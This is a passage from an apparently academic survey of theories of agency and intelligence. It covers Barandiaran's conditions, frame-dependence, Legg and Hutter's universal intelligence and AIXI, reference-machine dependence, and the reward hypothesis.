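Their *individuality* condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock holds together physically, but people still decide which parts belong to it as a clock. They argue that if an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer would be an agent whose own boundary needed another observer, and so on without end.

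This regress is a problem only for the view that things become individuals by being picked out, and an observer-based theory of agency doesn't have to include that view. Someone can draw a line around a clock even if nobody has drawn a line around that person.

Their second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, requires the agent to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Since neither energy use nor statistical influence captures this, they look at who controls the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form, their equations are

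dS/dt = F(S, E)  
dE/dt = G(S, E)  
Δp = H(S)

where S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment and p is one of the conditions that F and G depend on. The first two equations treat both sides alike. The third says that the agent sometimes changes p, which the environment normally doesn't do. Someone who dives from a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, under the same gravity. But the diver brought about the change from standing on solid ground to falling, by using the muscles to jump.

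Their *normativity* condition requires that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Planets can't fail to obey the laws of nature. It isn't enough for an observer to judge that a system has done well, because the standard would then be the observer's. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
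|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These judgments apply to a particular interaction, so a person who has tremors is still an agent when walking or talking. The bacterium meets all three conditions because of how it stays alive. Its chemical reactions produce and repair the membrane that separates it from the water, and the membrane keeps those reactions going. It would fall apart without a supply of energy, so some circumstances are good for it and others bad, regardless of who observes it. It helps maintain itself by swimming toward food.

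This answers the coffee cup example. The coffee reaches 20 °C by coming into equilibrium with the room and then stops changing, whereas a bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, generalizes the contrast by saying that in agents, goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws.

The example in the table is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. Some bacteria swim toward a chemical because receptors on their surface detect it, and they may do so even if it doesn't feed them. The bacterium in the table responds to whether the chemical is providing energy, which is closer to the kind of adaptation that *Discovering Agents* looks for.

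A thermostat fares much worse. It may well meet the asymmetry condition, because it changes the room's temperature by switching the heater on and off. But people decide where the thermostat ends and what temperature it should maintain. Nothing happens to the thermostat if it fails and the room gets cold.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow that some norms come from outside, such as the rules of a society, so their objection to the thermostat can't only be that its 20 °C target does too. They say that a person takes on a social norm, acts according to it and is affected by success or failure, for example through a change in social identity. The thermostat has no stake in the result. They rely mainly on intuition to claim that their three conditions are also sufficient for agency, since they find it hard to imagine something that meets all three and is not an agent.

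### Where a system's own norms could come from

Hamidi and Deacon look for the physical origin of norms. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its goal from an engineer, so its norms are "borrowed, not generated". This is still true if the agent has a built-in motive such as curiosity or empowerment, because the engineer chose that too. We could instead derive an organism's rewards from its need to keep its temperature and chemistry within certain limits, but then we have to explain where those limits come from, and the usual explanation is evolution.

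They argue that evolution can't complete the explanation either, because it has no goals and requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. These organisms must stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium, but that alone doesn't make something an agent. A candle flame, for example, is also far from equilibrium, but it burns through the wax that sustains it.

Hamidi and Deacon propose a process called *autogenesis*, which combines two kinds of chemistry: one in which molecules speed up each other's production, and one in which molecules join together to form a container. Alone, either process would soon use up its materials and stop. But if the reactions also produce the molecules that form the container, the container holds the catalysts together and keeps the reactions from continuing unchecked. When the container breaks, the reactions start again and rebuild it. This unit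 can succeed or fail at persisting, which Hamidi and Deacon regard as a minimal form of agency with a norm that nobody supplied.

This unit seems to fail the adaptation test. If the container began to destroy the catalysts, nothing in the model would lead the unit to build a different container. It would fall apart, just as a thermostat would keep sending the wrong signal to a converted heater. So a thing can have a norm of its own without being able to revise how it meets that norm. Hamidi and Deacon present their theory as a necessary starting point, not a full account of human agency. They also admit they haven't shown how a comparable process could start evolution in the brain, which they would need to show to connect the theory with learning.

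In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) ask how an action could begin within a system. We can trace a movement back from muscles to motor neurons and then the motor cortex, but no point stands out as the beginning. They propose that the action begins at a higher level of description. They also criticise observer-based theories for predicting behaviour without explaining the mechanism that produces it.

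A higher-level feature of a system does not automatically have causal influence. Suppose x describes all the neurons and X = b(x) is some overall feature of them, such as a belief. A law in which the belief influences the neurons has the form xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, Xₜ). But replacing Xₜ with b(xₜ) gives a law about neurons alone. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X, described in this way, has no influence of its own.

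They therefore add a list of symbols, c, which specifies an equation that the higher-level features are supposed to satisfy. The difference between the two sides of the equation is an error, which the lower level works to reduce. In simplified form,

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, error(cₜ, xₜ))  
cₜ₊₁ = P(cₜ)

The second law, P, plays the role of the "I" that starts actions. When P changes c, the error jumps, and the lower level moves until the new equation holds.

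Suppose a heating system uses a timer to keep the living room at the same temperature as the hall by day and as the bedroom by night. The timer's setting is c, and when it changes, the radiators adjust until the new pair of rooms match. Nothing in the two equations seems to exclude this system, although few people would call the timer an "I".

The timer's setting also has to be stored in some physical part. If we include that part in x, a single law describes the whole device, and c has no law of its own. If we leave it out, there are two laws. Ohmura and colleagues insist that their model violates no physical law, so they can accept that physics describes the whole device. But then the independence of the higher level depends on where we draw the line between the levels.

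Their claim to satisfy all three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues is also weaker than it sounds. They set aside how a system could determine its own boundary, and count individuality as satisfied because the "I" exists within the system. They also acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how the system would arrive at *meaningful* goals, which is a large part of what the normativity condition was supposed to explain.

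### The argument for frame-dependence

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a **reference frame**. A frame is a set of choices about what counts as the system's boundary, the source of its actions, a meaningful goal, and adaptation. They take these four conditions largely from Barandiaran and colleagues and make a separate claim about each.

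Nearly every agent arguably has several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An agent that contains a neural network might include all the network's layers or only the last few, and Jiang (2019) showed that quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on the choice. We can draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the heater. This choice affects the test in *Discovering Agents*, because converting the heater changes the effects of the thermostat's actions if the heater is outside the boundary, but changes the system we are testing if it is inside.

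They argue that whether something is the source of its own actions can depend on which variables we choose for the causal model. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings is a much better candidate for the source of its movement.

*Discovering Agents* accepts that its labels depend on which variables we include in the graph. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility, as though the mouse wanted to be on a particular square for its own sake. If we leave out the mouse's decision instead, the procedure can label the position as the decision.

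We can find an empty goal to fit any behaviour. For example, we could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it's a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, but Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

Finally, they claim that whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count. A policy that responds differently to different inputs looks adaptive if any change of output counts, but fixed if we notice that the same input always produces the same output. The thermostat that learns which action warms the room is an example, since its rule changes from round to round but its lifelong policy doesn't.

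Abel and colleagues then argue that agency consists of the last three properties, given a boundary. Since each property depends on a frame, they conclude that agency does too.

This step needs more support. The conclusion is about every measurement of agency, but most of the four claims are about many or nearly all systems, and the claim about the source of action is only that some cases exist. Even if each property varies with the frame, whether a system has all of them might not. Suppose a system counts as adaptive in some frames and as having a meaningful goal in others, but never both in the same frame. Both properties depend on the frame, but the system isn't an agent in any frame. To show that a system's agency depends on the frame, we need one complete and acceptable frame in which it is an agent and another in which it isn't.

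Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim as next steps. Without the definition, we don't know which combinations of choices count as acceptable frames, so we can't yet check whether such a pair of frames exists for the thermostat or for anything else.

### Relative and arbitrary

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. The passenger has only one correct speed in each frame, and a rule converts one speed into the other. Some facts, such as whether the passenger hits the carriage door, are the same in both frames.

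No one has yet given a rule for converting between the frames in Abel and colleagues' argument, or identified which facts about agency would be the same in all of them. But the comparison does show that calling agency relative leaves open whether the choice of frame is arbitrary. A choice is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer one option to another. Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and suggest that we could, for example, choose frames by their power to predict or explain. If that principle is sound, there is good reason to prefer some frames to others.

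The mouse example gives one reason to prefer one frame over another. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position appears to be its goal. If we add the cheese, we can test whether the mouse still cares about its position when the cheese no longer depends on that position, and it doesn't. The larger graph explains the result from the smaller one, but not the other way around. *Discovering Agents* also sets conditions on the variables, including that we know how to measure and change each one and that no value of one logically rules out a value of another.

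*Discovering Agents* considers a learning system with two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is higher when its estimates are more accurate. A detailed graph therefore shows two agents with different goals. A coarser graph leaves out the critic and shows a single agent that pursues the reward. The paper treats both graphs as accurate descriptions of the system.

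A third graph, which treats the critic as the only agent, seems reasonable but wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. So the number of agents can depend on how detailed the description is, but some descriptions are mistaken at any level of detail.

### The thermostat and the bacterium

Abel and colleagues think a thermostat is a difficult case because an observer has to supply its boundary and its goal, and Barandiaran and colleagues largely agree. Abel and colleagues conclude that its agency depends on the observer, so whether it is an agent has no answer until someone chooses a frame, and the answer can then be yes or no. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that it isn't an agent, even if someone finds it useful to treat it as one.

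The two accounts mainly disagree about whether a bacterium's agency depends on the observer. The frame-dependence argument uses a weaker version of the biological conditions. It requires a system to have a boundary and a goal, while Barandiaran and colleagues require it to produce its boundary and its norms. We can draw many boundaries around a bacterium, including one that takes in the surrounding drop of water, but only some follow the membrane that the bacterium builds and repairs. An observer's ability to draw a different boundary doesn't show that the membrane is also just the observer's choice.

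A defender of frame-dependence could reply that self-production is a principle for choosing frames, and that a biologist's interest in living things explains its appeal. The principle also leaves open some questions about what belongs to an organism. Many bacteria release enzymes to digest food, and some live in a layer of slime that they secrete together. Bacteria produce the enzymes and slime, which help keep them alive, but both lie outside the cell membrane. Biologists could disagree about whether to count them as part of the bacterium, as people could about Bohr's stick.

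Still, these disagreements are narrower than the ones about the thermostat. People who disagree about whether the slime is part of the bacterium can agree that the cell will die without energy, and that swimming toward food helps to prevent this. With the thermostat, there may be nothing in the device that settles whether its goal is a temperature, a comfortable room or a low heating bill.

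## Intelligence as reward earned across environments

In the reward-based account, the goal comes from outside the system as part of the percept, so there is no need to determine which goal belongs to the system. Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence called **universal intelligence** on this account. They condensed definitions from psychology and AI research into one sentence that defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then made each part of that sentence exact.

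### From a sentence to a formula

An agent tested on many different goals needs a way to find out what the current goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would rule out testing dogs, cats and most machines. Legg and Hutter therefore give the agent a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its present situation is. The rest of the percept is the *observation*, such as a temperature reading. One drawback is that a low total reward can mean either that the agent can't do the task or that it took a long time to work out what the task was.

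To measure how well an agent achieves its goal, we have to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 in every round from the start. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has a total of 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640.

Discounting later rewards by a factor γ would let us compare the two agents, but someone would have to choose γ. At γ = 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need more planning than that. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game qualifies if the prize starts at 50 cents and halves each round, but not if it pays a dollar for every win forever. With the halving prize, "always guess 1" has an expected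 value of 50 cents and "always guess 2" has an expected value of 25 cents. Each environment has its own schedule of rewards, so how much the future matters depends on how we weight the environments.

The "wide range" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This includes random environments such as flips of a fair coin, because a program can calculate that heads has a probability of 1/2 even though it cannot predict each flip. Legg and Hutter leave out all other environments because many have no finite description, so nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them.

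There are infinitely many computable environments, so we can't give them all equal weight and add up the results. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following **Occam's razor**, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers too and gives 58. Test designers count 10 as the right answer because its rule is simpler. A measure favours agents that reason this way only if it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

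### Kolmogorov complexity

We can measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length, in bits, is its **Kolmogorov complexity**, K. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a string of a trillion coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

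These programs run on a **reference machine**, a universal Turing machine that can simulate any other computer. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. The machine has to detect where a program ends, so no program may be the beginning of another.

If we toss a coin to choose each bit, we produce a particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n. Legg and Hutter accordingly give each environment μ a weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with 20 bits about one in a million. The weights of all environments add up to no more than 1.

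If we switch to another reference machine, we can still run the old programs by adding a translator, so the complexity of whatever we are describing rises by at most the translator's length, c bits. This increase hardly matters for very long strings, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c, or about 1,000 for a translator of only 10 bits.

### The score and the agent that maximises it

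The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum is over all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in environment μ. We can think of it as a lottery that picks an environment with probability 2^−K(μ) and places the agent there without telling it which one it is in. The agent's score is the reward it can expect from the lottery.

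**AIXI** is the agent with the highest possible score. It first gives each environment a probability proportional to 2^−K(μ), then updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after every percept. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weighs each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The player who suspected that the coin machine held biased coins reasoned in the same way, but considered only two environments, whereas AIXI considers every computable one. AIXI also assumes that it is not part of any of these environments.

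Legg and Hutter derived their formula for universal intelligence from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top rank under the formula is therefore not independent evidence for it.

### Simple learners and the playground slide

Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It can only play chess, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe.

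A basic learner that keeps a table of the average reward following each observation and action scores higher than either. It picks the action with the highest average nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. It can't learn to alternate between two actions, because its table doesn't include its previous action. A second learner can, because its table covers the last two rounds.

Both learners consider only the next reward, which is a mistake on Legg and Hutter's playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest or climb. In round k, resting earns 2^−(k+4) and climbing earns nothing. In the round after a climb, the agent slides down whatever it does and earns 2^−k, where k is now the number of that round. Over the first two rounds, the options compare as follows:

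rest, then rest: 1/32 + 1/64 ≈ 0.05  
climb, then slide: 0 + 1/4 = 0.25

An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest, because resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns nothing at first. An agent that adds up the next two rewards will climb, because climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two rounds. This is true throughout the game, even as the rewards shrink.

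If we assume that the agents already know the rewards, we can calculate what each of them earns on average over the whole game:

| Agent | Chance of climbing when at the bottom | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always rests | 0% | 0.063 |
| Looks one reward ahead | 5% | 0.082 |
| Acts at random | 50% | 0.225 |
| Looks two rewards ahead | 95% | 0.324 |
| Always climbs | 100% | 0.333 |

The agents that look ahead have a 5% chance of choosing the worse option because they act at random in one round out of ten.

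The random agent does much better on the slide than the agent that looks one reward ahead. Legg and Hutter expect even their basic learner to beat the random agent in almost all environments, though they give no proof. The slide is an exception, but a single environment makes little difference to the total. If the shortest program for the slide has 30 bits, looking two rewards ahead instead of one adds about 0.24 × 2^−30, or two ten-billionths, to an agent's score. The agent that looks further ahead ranks higher only if its total advantage in environments like the slide outweighs any losses elsewhere.

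### Punishments and the thermostats

The random agent's score is low but not zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) obtains a natural zero by allowing rewards from −1 to 1, where negative rewards are punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. An agent's mirror image treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. If an agent earns 0.6 in some environment, its mirror image earns −0.6 in the mirrored environment.

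Alexander and Hutter then choose a reference machine that makes each environment as complex as its mirror image. Every program begins with one of two keywords, one of which reverses all the rewards. On this machine, the score of an agent's mirror image is always the negative of the agent's own score.

An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same when their signs are flipped, so it is its own mirror image. Its score must therefore equal its own negative, which means it is zero. This applies to the random agent, the rock and all three thermostats, since none of them responds to a reward. Suppose the working thermostat earns 0.6 in an environment that rewards a comfortable room. It earns −0.6 in an equally complex environment that punishes comfort, and the two cancel. Deep Blue also scores zero, because it responds to the board and not to a separate reward signal, and each game that rewards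 winning has a counterpart that punishes it.

The table of replies gets the same score as the agent it copies, which could be very high. Legg and Hutter accept this because they judge agents only by their performance.

The working and reversed thermostats would get the same score even without the symmetry between reward and punishment. In an exercise, Alexander and Hutter consider machines on which relabelling the actions leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. On such a machine, swapping an agent's actions doesn't change its score, and swapping "heat" and "off" turns one thermostat into the other. Every environment in the sum has a goal, but a thermostat that keeps the room at 20 °C gets the same total as one that drives it away from 20 °C, because the environments that reward each outcome cancel out. To say that the working thermostat does better, we have to choose an environment.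 A thermostat that learned from its rewards when to heat could do well in both kinds of room.

A negative score can also reflect ability. An agent that reliably collects punishments has to be good at predicting them, just as someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers. Alexander and Hutter treat the score and its absolute value as equally valid measures, the first of performance and the second of how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

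### Estimating a score that no computer can calculate

No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To find the shortest program that produces a given string, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the programs that do. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists this as a major limitation of universal intelligence.

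Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a sequence that followed a pattern and still passed them all.

One could also replace K with a computable measure. Legg and Hutter suggest measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, such as Schmidhuber's Speed Prior. A short program that takes very long to run would then no longer count as simple.

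*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs, uses each one as an environment, and averages the rewards the agent earns. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the average gives simple environments more weight without calculating K.

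The programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols, and Legg and Veness added a ninth for random numbers. They gave each program 1,000 computation steps per round and discarded any that took longer. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and the first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, a device that Alexander and Hutter later adopted. Legg and Veness dropped the limit on total reward and used runs of a fixed length instead.

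They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs each, and tuned the learning agents' settings to get the best results. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as follows:

| Rank | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model and simulating possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
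| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation |
| 5 | Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| 6 | Random | Chooses at random; scores zero |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter runs, all the learning agents did worse, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Its score rose when it simulated more futures. A longer memory helped only up to a depth of about eight.

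In Legg and Veness's experiments, the approximation ranked a few learning algorithms in the order that experts would. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the experiments and got similar scores for Freq and the three Q-learning agents, but different scores for MC-AIXI.

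### Dependence on the reference machine

An agent's score depends on the reference machine, and in the worst case this makes the score almost meaningless. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by changing the *universal prior*, the starting weights on environments set by the reference machine. They use a discounted version of the measure, with scores between 0 and 1.

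Their main construction can make AIXI follow almost any policy that a computer can carry out. Take the policy of the stuck thermostat, which always sends "heat":

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the original lottery over all environments as long as the agent sends "heat". If the agent ever sends "off", it gets no reward from then on. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
2. Build a new prior that makes this environment 100 times as probable as the original lottery. An agent with this prior starts out about 99% sure that "off" leads to hell.
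3. Compare the actions. Sending "off" has an expected value of at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, even if the original lottery would then give the highest possible reward. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from continuing to send "heat", it does so.
4. Update the agent's beliefs. While the agent sends "heat", both possibilities predict the same percepts, so it remains 99% sure.

The agent will never discover its mistake unless its prospects with "heat" become very poor. Leike and Hutter call the new prior *dogmatic*, and they draw several conclusions from it and from a similar construction:

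- If we give AIXI a suitable dogmatic prior and score it with the original weights, it can come as close as we like to the lowest possible score.
- If we leave AIXI alone and change the weights used for scoring, its score can be close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. We only have to give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to the maximum reward forever.
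- For any policy that a computer can carry out, some universal prior puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. This includes doing nothing.

Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI extends, also depends on a reference machine, but a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors because a predictor sees the correct answer after each prediction. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a prior that discourages it from trying an action also prevents it from getting the evidence that would correct the prior.

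Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic machine is unnatural, but they don't have a general definition of a natural machine that would let us exclude it. One proposal is to require short translators to and from a standard machine. Choosing the standard machine raises the same problem, though, and the requirement may not exclude much. If we replace the factor of 100 in the example with 1,000, the dogmatic machine needs a translator of only about 10 bits to run the standard machine's programs. Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution.

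Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Legg and Veness's experiments give this some support. BF was the first and only language they tried, and the results barely changed when they varied the number of symbols or swapped the order of observation and reward. But these variants are all close relatives of one language, and the experiments didn't test machines designed to favour a particular policy.

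Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry between reward and punishment as one condition for a good machine. With a symmetric machine, "always heat" and acting at random would both score zero because they ignore rewards, so the measure would not rank the first above the second. But Alexander and Hutter also describe a very strange symmetric machine. It makes the score depend almost entirely on a single environment and its mirror image, in which the agent can in effect bet on whether a program of its choice will ever stop.

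They also suggest that the score's dependence on the machine may be useful. To measure chess intelligence, for example, we could choose a machine on which games like chess have short programs. This makes sense if universal intelligence is a family of measures, but Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that doesn't vary with a parameter, and a machine we can choose is such a parameter.

### Whether simple environments should count for more

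*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) objects that the measure is biased toward agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but Alexander argues that those with 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. The exact threshold depends on the reference machine, but since the weights sum to at most 1, a finite set of environments accounts for 99% of the total weight on any machine. In Legg and Veness's sample, almost 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer. They found that programs with fewer than five symbols didn't produce very interesting environments.

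In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they note that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature. Particles form molecules, for example, and molecules form living cells. They accept that simplicity can matter in choosing an algorithm, because a simpler one may need less computation, but they deny that this makes a simple hypothesis more likely to be true.

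Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we choose a reference machine, so the charge of vagueness doesn't apply to it. But choosing the machine means deciding what counts as simple, so two people with different ideas of simplicity could each find a machine that fits their own.

The objection about truth is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter call it rational to prefer simple hypotheses and note that intelligence tests also favour them, but neither point shows that the world is likely to be simple. A purely mathematical reply is that only finitely many environments fall below any given level of complexity, so weights with a finite total must eventually shrink toward zero as complexity grows. Any such weighting of infinitely many environments therefore favours simplicity in the long run. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity, and a 50-bit environment could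 still get more weight than a 10-bit one.

Dominitz and Manski prefer to start without weights. In decision theory, one option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. They would first discard every dominated option and then look for a reasonable way to choose among the rest, though they accept that no choice is best in all situations.

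However, Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other in this sense when agents face all computable environments, so the first step discards nothing. Any rival to the stuck thermostat must, after some history, send "off" where the stuck thermostat sends "heat". One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the next action is "heat" and no reward if it is "off". The stuck thermostat does better there, so the rival doesn't dominate it. To rank the two policies, we have to exclude some environments or weight some more than others.

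## Whether a reward signal can express every goal

Universal intelligence scores agents by the reward they earn, so it covers every goal only if every goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed in his **reward hypothesis** that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

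Proving or refuting the claim that a reward signal can express every goal requires an exact definition of a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. One policy serves a goal better than another if the lottery over histories that it produces ranks higher at every step from some point onward. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does.

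They also want the reward to be **Markov**, which means that it depends only on the latest percept and action. Without this condition, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. If a utility function u scores whole histories, we can pay the agent the change in u after each step:

reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before it)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising total reward is the same as maximising utility. But calculating each reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Rewards of this kind can also express the empty goals from the triviality proof, so we learn very little about a goal from knowing that such a reward can express it.

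### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal's ranking meets five conditions. The first four, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, hold exactly when the ranking amounts to maximising the expected value of some utility function. The fifth condition makes the reward Markov.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
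|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Serve both justice and mercy, with no view on how to trade one for the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Choose the cheaper of two temperatures unless the difference is noticeable |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | Get the most comfort for an average heating bill of at most $2 a day |
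| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | The same heating goal |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step | Press the same button in both rooms |

*Completeness* allows two options to be equally good but not incomparable. If an apple and a banana are equally good, adding a cent to the apple makes it the better option. But in a choice between a just outcome and a merciful one, making the just outcome slightly more just may not settle the choice, so the two may be incomparable rather than equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the more ordinary example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may have no common measure of value.

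Completeness concerns how one goal ranks histories. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution violates completeness because nobody can rank organisms that live in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. But a grasshopper could have a complete ranking of its own possible lives even if no ranking covers both grasshoppers and grass, so the argument doesn't show that any organism has an incomplete goal.

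*Transitivity* is harder to give up. Suppose a householder can't feel a half-degree difference and always takes the cheaper of two settings that feel the same. They prefer 19.5 °C to 20 °C, 19 °C to 19.5 °C, and so on down to 15 °C, but still prefer 20 °C to 15 °C. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal contains such a cycle.

A limit on an average can violate both *independence* and *continuity*. Suppose a heater has three settings:

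| Setting | Comfort | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | $0 |
| Low | 3 | $2 |
| High | 5 | $3 |

The goal is the greatest average comfort for an average bill of at most $2, and anything within the budget ranks above anything over it. "Low" ranks above "high" because "high" is over the budget. Now suppose a coin toss turns the heating off half the time under either setting. "Low or off" gives an average comfort of 1.5 for $1, and "high or off" gives 2.5 for $1.50. Both are within the budget, so "high or off" ranks above "low or off". Mixing each setting with "off" has reversed their order, which violates independence.

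These preferences violate continuity. "Off" ranks below "low" and above "high", so continuity requires some mixture of "low" and "high" to be exactly as good as "off". But a mixture with any chance of "high" costs more than $2 on average, so it ranks below "off". Without that chance, the mixture is simply "low", which ranks above "off".

The best policy for this goal is to choose at random, picking "high" with probability 2/3 and "off" otherwise, which gives an average comfort of 3.3 at an average cost of exactly $2. As with utility functions in general, no reward can make a randomised policy the only best one. Hamidi and Deacon think that organisms have goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget".

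Their argument works only if the limit is on an average or a probability. If the householder wanted no single day's bill to exceed $2, a utility function could give a low score to every day over the limit and still satisfy independence. An animal's lethal body temperature is a similar limit, because it applies within each life. Showing that animals violate independence would require evidence that they limit their probability of dying, and don't just treat death as a very bad outcome.

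### Attitudes to risk

Many people prefer a guaranteed dollar to an even chance of two dollars or nothing. This preference is compatible with the first four conditions, because the second dollar may be worth less to them than the first. But it can conflict with temporal indifference, because the value of the next dollar then depends on how many came before.

Some of these attitudes still have a Markov reward, because Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step. Suppose x dollars have a utility of 1 − 2^−x. We can give a reward of 1/2 for each dollar and halve the value of everything that comes after it. Two dollars then give a total reward of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is their utility. If the utility is instead the square root of the number of dollars, no choice of rewards and discounts like this works, and the reward has to depend on a running total.

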